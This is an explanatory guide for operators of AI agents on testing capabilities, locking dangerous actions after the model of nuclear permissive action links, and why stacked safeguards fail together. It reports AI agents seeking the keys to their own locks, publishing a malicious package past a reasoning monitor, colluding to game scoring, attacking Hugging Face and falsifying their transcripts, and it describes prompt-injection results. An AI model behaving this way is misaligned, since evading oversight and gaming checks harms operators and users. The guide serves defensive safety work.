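An operator can begin with the system card, where a developer reports its safety tests of a model. The card for GPT-6.2 has chapters on biological and cyber threats, AI self-improvement and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through these chapters in order. For each result, a reader should look for the harness, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. The retailer can learn from a card that a model's hacking ability has risen sharply, which makes a password left in a ticket more dangerous. But OpenAI has never seen the company's support desk, so the retailer can't learn from the card whether the model can empty it.

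The operator has to run its own tests of what the model can do, using its own harness and a copy of the system filled with dummy data. The inventory's "worst action" entries are a good place to start. For each one, the team should ask for the action directly, ask for something that the action would make easier, put the request inside a customer's message, and make the safer tool return an error. The error test matters because *When Lower Privileges Suffice* found that models choose tools with more privileges than they need more often after a failure. Testing five actions in these four ways, with ten attempts at each, takes 200 runs, which a script could probably finish overnight. One success is enough to mark the model as able to take the action, but it may still succeed on rare occasions even if all ten attempts fail.

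The team should also raise any limit that could hide an ability. Suppose Helen Marsh wants to know whether the agent could find and delete everything one customer has written, including tickets sent from other email addresses. The agent is limited to 20 tool calls and stops each time with the job half done. When the limit is raised to 100, it finishes in 31 calls. The model already had the ability and only the limit stopped it, and a developer might raise that limit next month for an unrelated reason.

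Operators need to repeat the same tests after each model upgrade. Irregular gave two of OpenAI's models 226 hacking challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86.

A model can change while keeping its name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes an earlier UK institute test that compared two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The older version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six. This difference could be luck, because if the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version also succeeded three times on an industrial network that no model had beaten before. When operators compare their own results,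 a success at a task the old model never completed deserves more attention than a small change in a success rate.

Where the agent's work doesn't need an action, taking the action away is usually quicker than testing it.

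## Locking dangerous actions until someone else releases them

An operator can't remove every dangerous action, because some are part of the agent's job. Suppose the retailer also has an agent that maintains its databases and has to delete an old one about three times a month. The same permission would let the agent delete the live customer database at any time. The operator needs a lock that only someone other than the agent can release. The classic example is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps the weapon unusable until someone enters a code supplied from elsewhere.

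### American weapons on allied bases

The United States put nuclear weapons in Western Europe in the 1950s because it could not keep a large enough army there to stop a Soviet invasion. Under US law only the president could authorise their use, yet some were kept ready on allied missiles and aircraft. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, describes how uneasy this made the US government. Greece and Turkey were hostile to each other, and the Soviet Union feared German access to nuclear weapons. Anyone who held a weapon and knew how to arm it could use it without the president's permission.

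The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), known as NSAM-160, is President Kennedy's order to fit locks to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, in American hands as well as allied ones. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed what such a lock could be for, from the easiest purpose to the hardest:

- stopping one psychotic individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
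- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle;
- making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it.

Wiesner expected the locks available in 1962 to work well against a lone psychotic and to deter soldiers from unauthorised use. For the last purpose, a weapon would also have to destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the most extensive of five plans, which would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

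American generals at first opposed locks on nuclear weapons because, according to Bellovin, they resented the suggestion that Washington could not trust them and feared that a faulty lock would leave them with a useless weapon. They later accepted the locks because these let them keep small nuclear weapons near the front line, where Soviet troops might capture the weapons but could not use them. Similarly, an operator can let an AI agent do more of a job if the most dangerous step is locked until someone else releases it.

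The locks were installed slowly. Some American nuclear weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974, so anyone who relied on the 1962 order to know whether weapons were locked would have been wrong about some of them for more than a decade. In 1981, half of all permissive action links (PALs) were still mechanical combination locks.

### A switch in the arming path

*Building the Bombs* (Loeber, 2002), a history from the weapons laboratory Sandia, describes a typical permissive action link (PAL) as a lock with a motor-driven switch inside the weapon. The arming signal can't pass until the switch closes. The president's order travels down the chain of command to the officer in charge of the weapon, who has the code entered from a controller on the ground or in the aircraft. The Air Force received the first of these locks in 1961, for its Jupiter missiles.

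Recent codes have six or twelve digits, and a weapon locks up after too many wrong tries. That limit matters as much as the length of the code. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so someone who could try one every second would find it within twelve days. If the weapon allowed only ten tries, their chance of finding it would be 1 in 100,000.

PALs come in lettered categories. The simplest covered the socket for a plug that the weapon needed before it could arm. According to a description quoted in *pals*, a 1998 mailing list message, the next locks, Category B, let crews check a code, relock the weapon or change the code, and a later version added the limit on wrong tries. The message also claims that crews changing a code occasionally loaded the wrong one, and that the weapon then had to go back to the factory. This is weak evidence, but anyone who changes a lock's key should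 test for this fault. Early PALs could be bypassed, with difficulty, but Bellovin found no sign that anyone could bypass Category F, the newest.

The designs are secret, and Bellovin concedes that he doesn't know for certain how PALs work. Published work on related devices suggests that the lock blocks a path that any attempt to use the weapon must take, and that the code isn't stored inside the lock, so taking it apart doesn't reveal the code. Nuclear Weapon Archive also describes PALs that require two different codes at nearly the same time, so that nobody can arm the weapon alone.

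Such a lock protects people even when those holding the weapon don't know what they have. The crew that flew six warheads from Minot in 2007 could not have armed them, because that required codes kept elsewhere. War on the Rocks lists safety in transit and storage as a purpose of PALs. The need for codes suggests that the Minot warheads had PALs, but a control on the missile or the aircraft can also require a code. Either way, the lock protected only against a nuclear explosion, not against a dropped missile or a crash.

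### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders its use and never at any other time. Weaver calls this the "Always/Never" problem in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Any part that keeps a weapon from going off at the wrong time can also break and stop it from working when ordered. The US Army objected for this reason in the late 1950s, when Sandia's engineers wanted to add a safety switch to missile warheads.

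Suppose a lock wrongly opens once in 100 attempts and wrongly stays shut once in 100. With two such locks in a row, and failures that are independent of each other,

chance that both wrongly open = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

chance that at least one stays shut = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

The second lock makes wrongful use a hundred times rarer but almost doubles the chance that the weapon fails when somebody needs it.

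Wiesner reassured Kennedy about readiness by pointing out that commanders could always give the code to the American officer who guarded the weapon. That would restore the old state of readiness, but it would also let the officer unlock the weapon without anyone else's approval.

### The Minuteman code

NSAM-160 applied to weapons assigned to NATO, so it did not cover Minuteman, a long-range missile based in silos in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off deciding whether to give Minuteman a PAL until it had a feasibility report, according to a summary of the United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The missiles did get a coded control at their launch centres. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed that the code was eight zeros until 1977.

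Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, accused the Air Force of caring more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. A congressional committee eventually asked whether the launch code had really been eight zeros. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the answer, which was that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

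The documents favour Blair. Blair (2015) quotes a 1973 operating manual in which the code switches stood at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for changing them. According to the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, the command needed in 1977 to remove the enabling code from the launch centres. The crews therefore already had the code, whatever its digits, even if the manual describes only the switches' resting position, as the Air Force might argue. New panels then required a code that would arrive with the launch order. The command made the change because it wanted to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift, which would leave nobody to watch the other.

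Bellovin (2004), in *Re: "The secret code is 00000000"*, points out that Blair confused two devices. A PAL is inside the warhead, while the Minuteman code belonged to a "use control system", which governs the launch. The difference matters if a thief removes the warhead, but either device could stop a crew from launching on its own. Bellovin goes too far when he writes that the threat behind PALs had nothing to do with American launch officers, since Wiesner's list included "our own or allied military forces".

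A company can repeat the Air Force's mistake by requiring a password to delete a database and storing the password in a file the agent can read. An auditor needs to ask who can get the password, because asking only whether deletion requires one would miss this problem.

### Why accidents need separate protection

A PAL is designed to stop people, but a crash or a fire can also produce the same electrical signals as a deliberate order. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened. Weaver draws on a 1969 memo in which Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, found that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a switch still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

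On many bombs of that period, a 28-volt signal from the aircraft moved this kind of switch, and a loose wire could supply that voltage as an aircraft broke apart. Jones also knew of several flights on which a short circuit or somebody's mistake had moved the switch to the armed position while the crew believed the capability was off.

Earlier designers had assumed that accidents would disable a weapon, for example because solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, explain that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. Sandia's later designs surround the detonators with a barrier and rely on three things:

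- A strong link is a rugged switch in the barrier that keeps energy out unless it receives the right pattern of pulses.
- That pattern, the unique signal, is one that an accident is very unlikely to produce.
- A weak link is a part the weapon can't work without, such as a capacitor that melts early in a fire, so that the weapon is dead before the strong link or the barrier fails.

The pattern often has 24 steps, each of which moves one of two drivers. There are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, such patterns, and most strong links lock up at the first wrong step, so a random series of pulses would have about one chance in 16.8 million of opening the switch. Accidents don't produce purely random pulses, so engineers also analyse each pattern against the signals that accidents do produce. The official standard, set in 1968, allows at most one chance in a million of a nuclear explosion per accident.

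A unique signal does not have to be secret. Bellovin notes that the pattern is unclassified, because it guards against accidental signals, such as those from a burning wire, and secrecy doesn't help with those. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) describes the signal's purpose as an unambiguous communication of intent. Software has an equivalent in the box that asks users to type a database's name before they delete it. The box works well against accidental clicks but does little against an agent that has decided to delete the database, because the agent can type the name. To stop an agent's deliberate actions, an operator needs a secret that the agent doesn't have.

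### A lock for deleting databases

The retailer could lock its maintenance agent's deletions like this:

1. The agent's own credential lets it inspect and copy databases. It can't delete or overwrite them, so deletion is locked by default.
2. To have a database deleted, the agent sends its identifier to a small release program on another machine. Only that program has a credential that can delete.
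3. The program looks up the database's name, its size, the last time anyone wrote to it and the date of its newest backup. It shows these facts to an engineer, along with the agent's reason.
4. The engineer approves the request on a device that the agent can't reach. If the database is live, a second engineer has to approve it too.
5. The program confirms that the facts have not changed, deletes that one database and cancels the approval. An approval that nobody uses expires after five minutes.

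With the release program, the agent never holds the credential. Sending the agent a credential that lasts five minutes would be simpler, but in that time it could delete a different database, or several.

Each release covers one database, so a mix-up between staging and production, like the one at PocketOS, would go through only if an engineer approved it despite seeing the words "live" and "last written 40 seconds ago". The time limit also reduces how long deletion is possible. Three deletions a month, open for at most five minutes each, add up to at most three hours a year (36 × 5 = 180 minutes), compared with 8,760 hours for a permanent permission.

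Staff should be able to see whether the lock is open, which the crews in Jones's memo apparently could not. A screen can list every approval in force, and an alarm can go off if one lasts longer than ten minutes. Each night a script should test "never" by trying to delete a dummy database without approval, which must fail. It should then test "always" by trying again with a test approval that works only on dummies, which must succeed. After three refusals, the program should stop accepting requests until a person finds out why the agent keeps sending them.

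If the release program breaks down, nobody can delete anything through it. That is the right way to fail for old databases, because keeping them longer only uses some storage. For emergencies, the retailer can keep a second deletion credential in a safe that takes two people to open. Some other actions should go ahead without a release. An agent that disconnects hacked accounts may have to act at three in the morning, and waiting for two engineers to release the lock could do more harm than the occasional wrong disconnection.

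A company with only one engineer can't ask a second person to approve a deletion the same day. It can instead delay each approved deletion for 24 hours and send the engineer a reminder before it happens. The engineer then looks at the request again, without the pressure of a half-finished job.

### What current systems enforce

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) describes AgentWarden, a research system that checks an agent's tool calls from outside the model. It works with OpenClaw, a popular free program for running personal agents, which by default offers at least 15 tools for every task. AgentWarden first sorts the task into a type, such as summarising or web research, and removes the tools that type doesn't need, leaving 4 of 15 for a summary. A separate program then inspects each tool call before OpenClaw can run it. Fixed rules block the most dangerous calls in about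 0.1 milliseconds, and a small language model judges many of the rest in about 0.8 seconds.

In a trial of 500 tasks, AgentWarden stopped all 70 attempts to run commands and all 8 to start another agent session. It also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files, roughly a fifth of everything it blocked. Of the 100 tasks designed as attacks, AgentWarden blocked 38 and the model refused 54. Sidik and Rokach say the attempts that passed in the other 8 were benign.

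AgentWarden did much worse on AgentDojo, a standard test in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 90.3% of cases without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. They worked mainly through tools that the agent was allowed to use, so blocking other tools made little difference. Any lock that blocks tools by name can fail in the same way, because an agent with permission to send mail can send it to the wrong person.

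As a lock for the retailer's databases, AgentWarden puts enforcement in the right place, because the model can't use persuasion to get around a fixed rule. But it blocks a call outright instead of asking someone to release it. It also chooses which tools the agent may use based on the session's first message, so anyone who can write that message can influence what the agent may do. And it inspects only the calls that pass through it, so it wouldn't restrict another program with the same database password.

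Commercial agents mostly ask the user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five of them in May and June 2026:

| Agent | What releases an action | Problem they found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | The user, every time | No way to approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing; the agent acts freely in a remote browser | Opened Gmail without asking |
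| Codex | The user, or a model if the user switches that on | Automatic review covers every tool in the session or none |
| Claude chatbot | The user, and sometimes a model | Created an email draft without asking, although the setting was "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | The user | No way within the app to take back access to a folder |

The Claude chatbot's draft did no harm because nobody had sent it. But the "Needs approval" setting did not always require a person's approval, and the chatbot gave no notice when it didn't. An operator who had recorded that setting as a lock would have been wrong, and could have found out only by testing it. Old Cowork sessions also kept their access, so a permission the user had forgotten could become active again when someone reopened the session.

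These products change often, so any of the five may behave differently by now. Michael and Roesner also could not see the products' code. An operator can repeat the test in a few minutes by setting an action to require approval, asking for that action in several ways, and checking whether an approval request appears.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems, mostly from research papers. Twelve enforce their rules without leaving the decision to an AI model, which makes them more predictable. But only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and a permission that can't be withdrawn is a poor fit for an agent that may run for months. None came with a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

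### How people answer approval requests

In 1971 the Soviet Union turned down an American offer of PAL technology. According to Bellovin, the Soviets preferred to have people watch each other, and gave the army, the KGB and a political officer each a part in controlling the weapons. Most commercial agents rely on one person, usually the same person who gave the agent the task and wants it finished.

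Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests for permission. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves favorably in surveys, so the real figures are probably worse.

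One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Taken literally, that is 360 requests an hour, which would take 90 minutes to read at 15 seconds each.

People say they are more careful when more is at stake. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests. 69.2% said they were less likely to give permission to delete, and 23.4% said they never would. This is encouraging for a lock that covers only a few serious actions, though people may not behave as they report.

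Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% user approval rate for requests made by the coding agent Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't show that approval is a formality, because a careful user of a well-behaved agent would also approve nearly everything. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and its user refuses 70, those 70 might include all five harmful requests or none.

An experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, is more informative because it tracked overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. Surprisingly, the people who wrote rules blocked less of the overreach than either of the other groups. But they had set most of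 their rules to "ask", which postponed those decisions until the agent was about to act, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach when asked.

That is fairly strong evidence against making approval the only barrier. It is weaker evidence against requiring approval for rare, serious actions, since a simulated day full of requests isn't much like three deletions a month. The retailer can test its own engineers by planting requests they should refuse, such as one to delete a dummy database marked as live. If they refuse 30 out of 30, the company can be 95% confident that they would approve fewer than about one in ten requests of that kind. The company should tell them that it runs these tests, but not when.

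The wording of the request also affects the decision. In the survey, 31.8% of respondents looked at the name of the file and 25.2% at the command or title. Approving a request to "clean up unused storage" could delete a company's main database. The release program should state the consequence first, for example "Permanently deletes the live customer database, 2.1 million records, newest backup 19 days old".

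### How an agent differs from a bomb

The safety record of nuclear weapons can't show how much PALs contributed. Weaver reports that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authorisation, but that was also true before PALs existed, and some weapons went without them for years after Kennedy's order. The better argument for PALs is that they make a weapon useless to anyone without the code, though this argument applies only partly to software.

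Unlike a bomb, an AI agent may look for the key to its own lock, as the agent at PocketOS did. It may also try another route after a refusal, or give the engineer a misleading reason for its request. The operator has to store the key where the agent can't reach it and keep checking that it is still out of reach, because a colleague may later paste the release program's password into a document the agent can read.

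Nuclear weapons are also easier to lock because nobody uses them in ordinary work. A PAL can stay locked for its whole life without annoying anyone, but a lock on an agent's daily tasks would produce so many requests that people would stop reading them. The operator should therefore lock very few actions. If the maintenance agent needed 40 releases a day, the retailer would do better to move routine deletions to a separate system that holds only disposable copies, where the agent could delete freely.

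Defining the dangerous act is the hardest part of applying this kind of lock to AI agents. Every way of setting off a warhead goes through its detonators, so its designers know where to put the switch. A database has no single point like that. An agent without permission to delete it could still overwrite every record with blanks, change a setting so that records expire after one day, or lose the encryption key that makes them readable. A lock on the delete command would prevent none of these, because each needs a different permission.

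The operator can block the routes it thinks of and limit how many records the agent may change in an hour. It can also keep a spare copy of the data, an option that weapons designers don't have. If the retailer copies its database every night to an account that the agent can't reach and that blocks all deletions for 30 days, the agent can destroy at most a day's work by any of these routes, provided somebody notices within those 30 days.

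## Why several checks can fail together

An operator who has listed, tested and locked an agent's capabilities may expect each safeguard to catch what the others miss. The Air Force relied on the same idea at Minot, where four groups in turn had to check what the missiles carried. The sociologist Charles Perrow believed that some systems will have accidents no matter how many checks they have, and that adding more can make things worse. Critics have disputed this for forty years, and AI agents now provide new evidence.

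### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The staff misread the situation and cut back the reactor's cooling water.

*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) classifies systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that people can't step in. A system can have one property without the other. In Perrow's examples, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled because another teacher can replace an absent one.

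In a system with both properties, a small failure can become a disaster. Parts fail all the time, and sooner or later two failures combine in a way nobody planned for. By the time the staff understand what is happening, the damage has spread. Perrow called this a normal accident, meaning that such accidents follow from the system's structure, not that they are frequent.

Perrow thought extra safeguards could not solve this problem, because each one is another part that can fail, give a false signal or interfere with something else. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Changing who is in charge doesn't solve it either. *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book, explains that staff need freedom to react to surprises, but tight coupling calls for central control because each person's actions affect everyone else's work. Perrow concludes in The Montreal Review's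 *Normal Accidents* that perhaps such a system should not exist if it could also cause a catastrophe.

### Close calls with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with the more optimistic view that well-run organisations can prevent serious accidents. His cases included the Cuban missile crisis, the missile-warning system and a bomber crash in Greenland.

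A safeguard can create a new danger. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the Thule air base. The bomber had been circling as a backup for the base's warning radar, so that its crew could report whether the base was under attack if the radar went silent. If the bomber had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, headquarters would have lost the radar and its backup at the same time, and might have mistaken the loss for a Soviet attack.

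Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan concludes that the military had done its job "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should have expected. He blamed the shortfall on the limits of organisations in general, not on incompetence. His evidence shows that good organisations came close to disaster, but it doesn't settle whether safeguards or luck prevented one.

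### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

The optimistic view came from researchers who studied organisations that do dangerous work and have few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) reported on US Navy aircraft carriers, which they were studying alongside air traffic control and a Californian power grid.

Rochlin and colleagues credited constant retraining with keeping aircraft carriers safe, even though almost the whole crew changes every 40 months and nobody aboard knows every task needed to fly the aircraft. Nearly everyone is teaching one job while learning another. They also found that even the most junior sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and that nobody punished sailors who turned out to be wrong. When one ship lost two weeks of training to save money, the researchers saw higher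 risks.

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. This drop supports the optimists only so far as good habits caused it, and the figures can't separate the effect of habits from that of better equipment. The Navy also changed its aircraft and ships in those decades. Carriers got angled decks, for example, which let a pilot who misses the landing take off again instead of hitting parked aircraft.

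### Leveson's objections to both sides

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) approached the dispute from an engineering perspective and found both sides wrong about coupling. Perrow classed whole industries as complex and tightly coupled, including nuclear weapons, which have never exploded by accident, and airliners, which rarely crash. Mining ranked low on his chart but has killed many people. Perrow also admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the coupling partly from the accident record, which would make the argument circular.

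The nuclear weapons example is weaker evidence than it seems, because eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion are still consistent with a rate as high as about one every 27 years. A series of clean test runs has the same limitation.

Leveson and colleagues make the stronger objection that neither air traffic control nor a carrier in peacetime is a good test of Perrow's theory, which concerns systems without slack. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Peacetime carriers can delay or divert flights. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the carrier researchers studied units within larger organisations, such as a carrier's flight operations, which may not be typical of the whole organisation.

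Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. When its legs unfolded, they produced a brief signal that the software treated as a landing, so it shut off the engines too early. Checking each part alone would have found nothing wrong. The retailer's rule that pays store credit on tagged tickets is dangerous in the same way, because the ticketing and billing systems both do what their owners intended.

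Operators can partly choose how complex and tightly coupled their systems are. Leveson and colleagues rank duplicate safeguards among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts.

### The arithmetic of five checks

The usual case for adding checks rests on multiplication. Suppose that each of five checks misses one dangerous case in 100. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five miss the same case is

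0.01^5 = 0.0000000001, or one in 10 billion.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures come from one shared cause, which makes all the checks fail at once. If *p* is the chance that one check misses and *β* is the shared part, the chance that all *n* checks miss is roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)^*n*

With five checks, this is (0.1 × 0.01) + 0.009^5, or about one in 1,000. The five checks fail together ten million times as often as the first calculation suggested, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Extra checks therefore stop helping very soon:

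| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Reducing the share of failures that checks have in common lowers the miss rate much more than adding checks does. Two checks that share only 1% of their failures both miss about one case in 5,000, a fifth of the rate for the five checks in the table.

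When one cause makes several checks fail together, engineers call it common-cause failure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) collects examples from aviation and spaceflight. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance computers, and in 1996 both shut down within milliseconds of each other because the same number was too large for them. On a three-engined airliner, one maintenance team left the same seals out of every engine. Using different designs helps, but experiments show that they still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

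Nobody can look up *β* for a set of AI safeguards, but an operator can estimate the joint failure rate by planting dangerous cases and counting how many get past every safeguard. If the operator plants 3,000 cases and at least one safeguard catches each of them, the joint failure rate is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to the kinds of case that somebody thought to plant.

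A safeguard can also cause harm. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine fails on one flight in ten and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is 2.8% a flight with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Similarly, a monitoring agent that needs a credential for every database gives an attacker another way into all of them.

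### When people know that others are checking

People also affect each other's work. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. One reason is shirking, where each person works less hard because somebody else will probably catch a mistake. Another is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. An operator would overcompensate by giving an agent wider permissions because a monitor is watching it.

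Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. It apparently crashed because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that the reviewers would have looked harder if there had been fewer of them, which is plausible but hard to establish from one crash.

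The size of the effect matters a great deal. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's model, in which one guard alone is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fixed fraction. If the guards otherwise act independently, these rules give the following chances of stopping an attack:

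| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, the best number of guards is two. Under the mildest rule, a sixth guard does no harm but adds almost nothing. Bunn had no data to show which rule is right and recommended using mock attacks to find out. The retailer could also test this by comparing how many of its planted approval requests get through with one approver and with two.

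### A monitor misled by the model's reasoning

AI provides a clear case of a shared cause. After its Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught them. One type of monitor reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted that conclusion.

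The model and the monitor therefore made the same mistake, and a second monitor reading the same reasoning might well have made it too. Checks that worked differently did better. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably. The anti-hacking filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and another filter would have blocked two of them.

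These results support using different kinds of check, but they come from incidents that Anthropic already understood. Another kind of shared cause is that testers routinely switch off hacking filters to measure what a model can do, so the filters are missing from the tests in which a model is attempting to hack.

### Teams of AI agents

Agents can also leave a problem for someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that used the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

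The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. They could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a perfect program that treated 27 of those would still cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 a patient.

The share of cases that a program caught therefore showed how the agents had balanced safety against cost.

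In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents produced programs that caught, on average, 59 percentage points fewer cases than those of a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for two other models. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

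The sepsis transcripts suggest why. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours, the gap fell to 4 points, so the behaviours statistically account for 84% of the original gap.

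This is good evidence of diffused responsibility, but it doesn't prove that diffused responsibility caused the whole gap. The language model that labelled the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. In the news task, the same behaviours explained much less.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everyone. None of these worked reliably, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably work either.

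The best remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system. This brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. It worked less well for Opus 4.6 on the news task. All the models tested were Anthropic's.

The shirkers Sagan describes do less because they expect others to make up the difference. The agents mostly seem to have done only the parts of the job that the manager gave them, which is often what an operator wants. In both cases nobody takes charge of the whole job, and adding reviewers doesn't fix that.

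### The agents that were supposed to be isolated

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest AI has come to the unforeseen interactions that Perrow described. OpenAI had given hacking exercises to tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an internal service that supplied software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

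The package service was an ordinary convenience, but it did not keep its users' activity separate. Some agents noticed traces of others and began to leave messages. Many of them had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scoring. METR believes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the agents wanted hidden answers, but METR's account is more reliable because its team had about 1,300 transcripts.

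Testing any one sandbox could have missed the problem, because it lay in what the sandboxes shared. The agents also weakened a second safeguard, the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR's team evaluated contained small falsified passages, so an investigator could not fully trust the transcripts.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and let OpenAI remove confidential details. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from its data. The totals are therefore approximate, but the main finding is based on the messages themselves.

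Two outside experts, neither of whom knew the full setup, thought ordinary precautions would have helped. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world completely. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the agents had been neither well contained nor well monitored.

### Where Perrow's theory fits AI

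Perrow's theory requires an unexpected interaction and too little time to stop it. Few of the failures described so far had both:

| Failure | Unexpected interaction? | Time to step in | A simple check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads at Minot | No | Overnight | Look at one missile on each pylon |
| Knight Capital | Yes | 45 minutes | Compare the code on all eight servers |
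| PocketOS | Partly | Nine seconds | Try the token on an empty volume |
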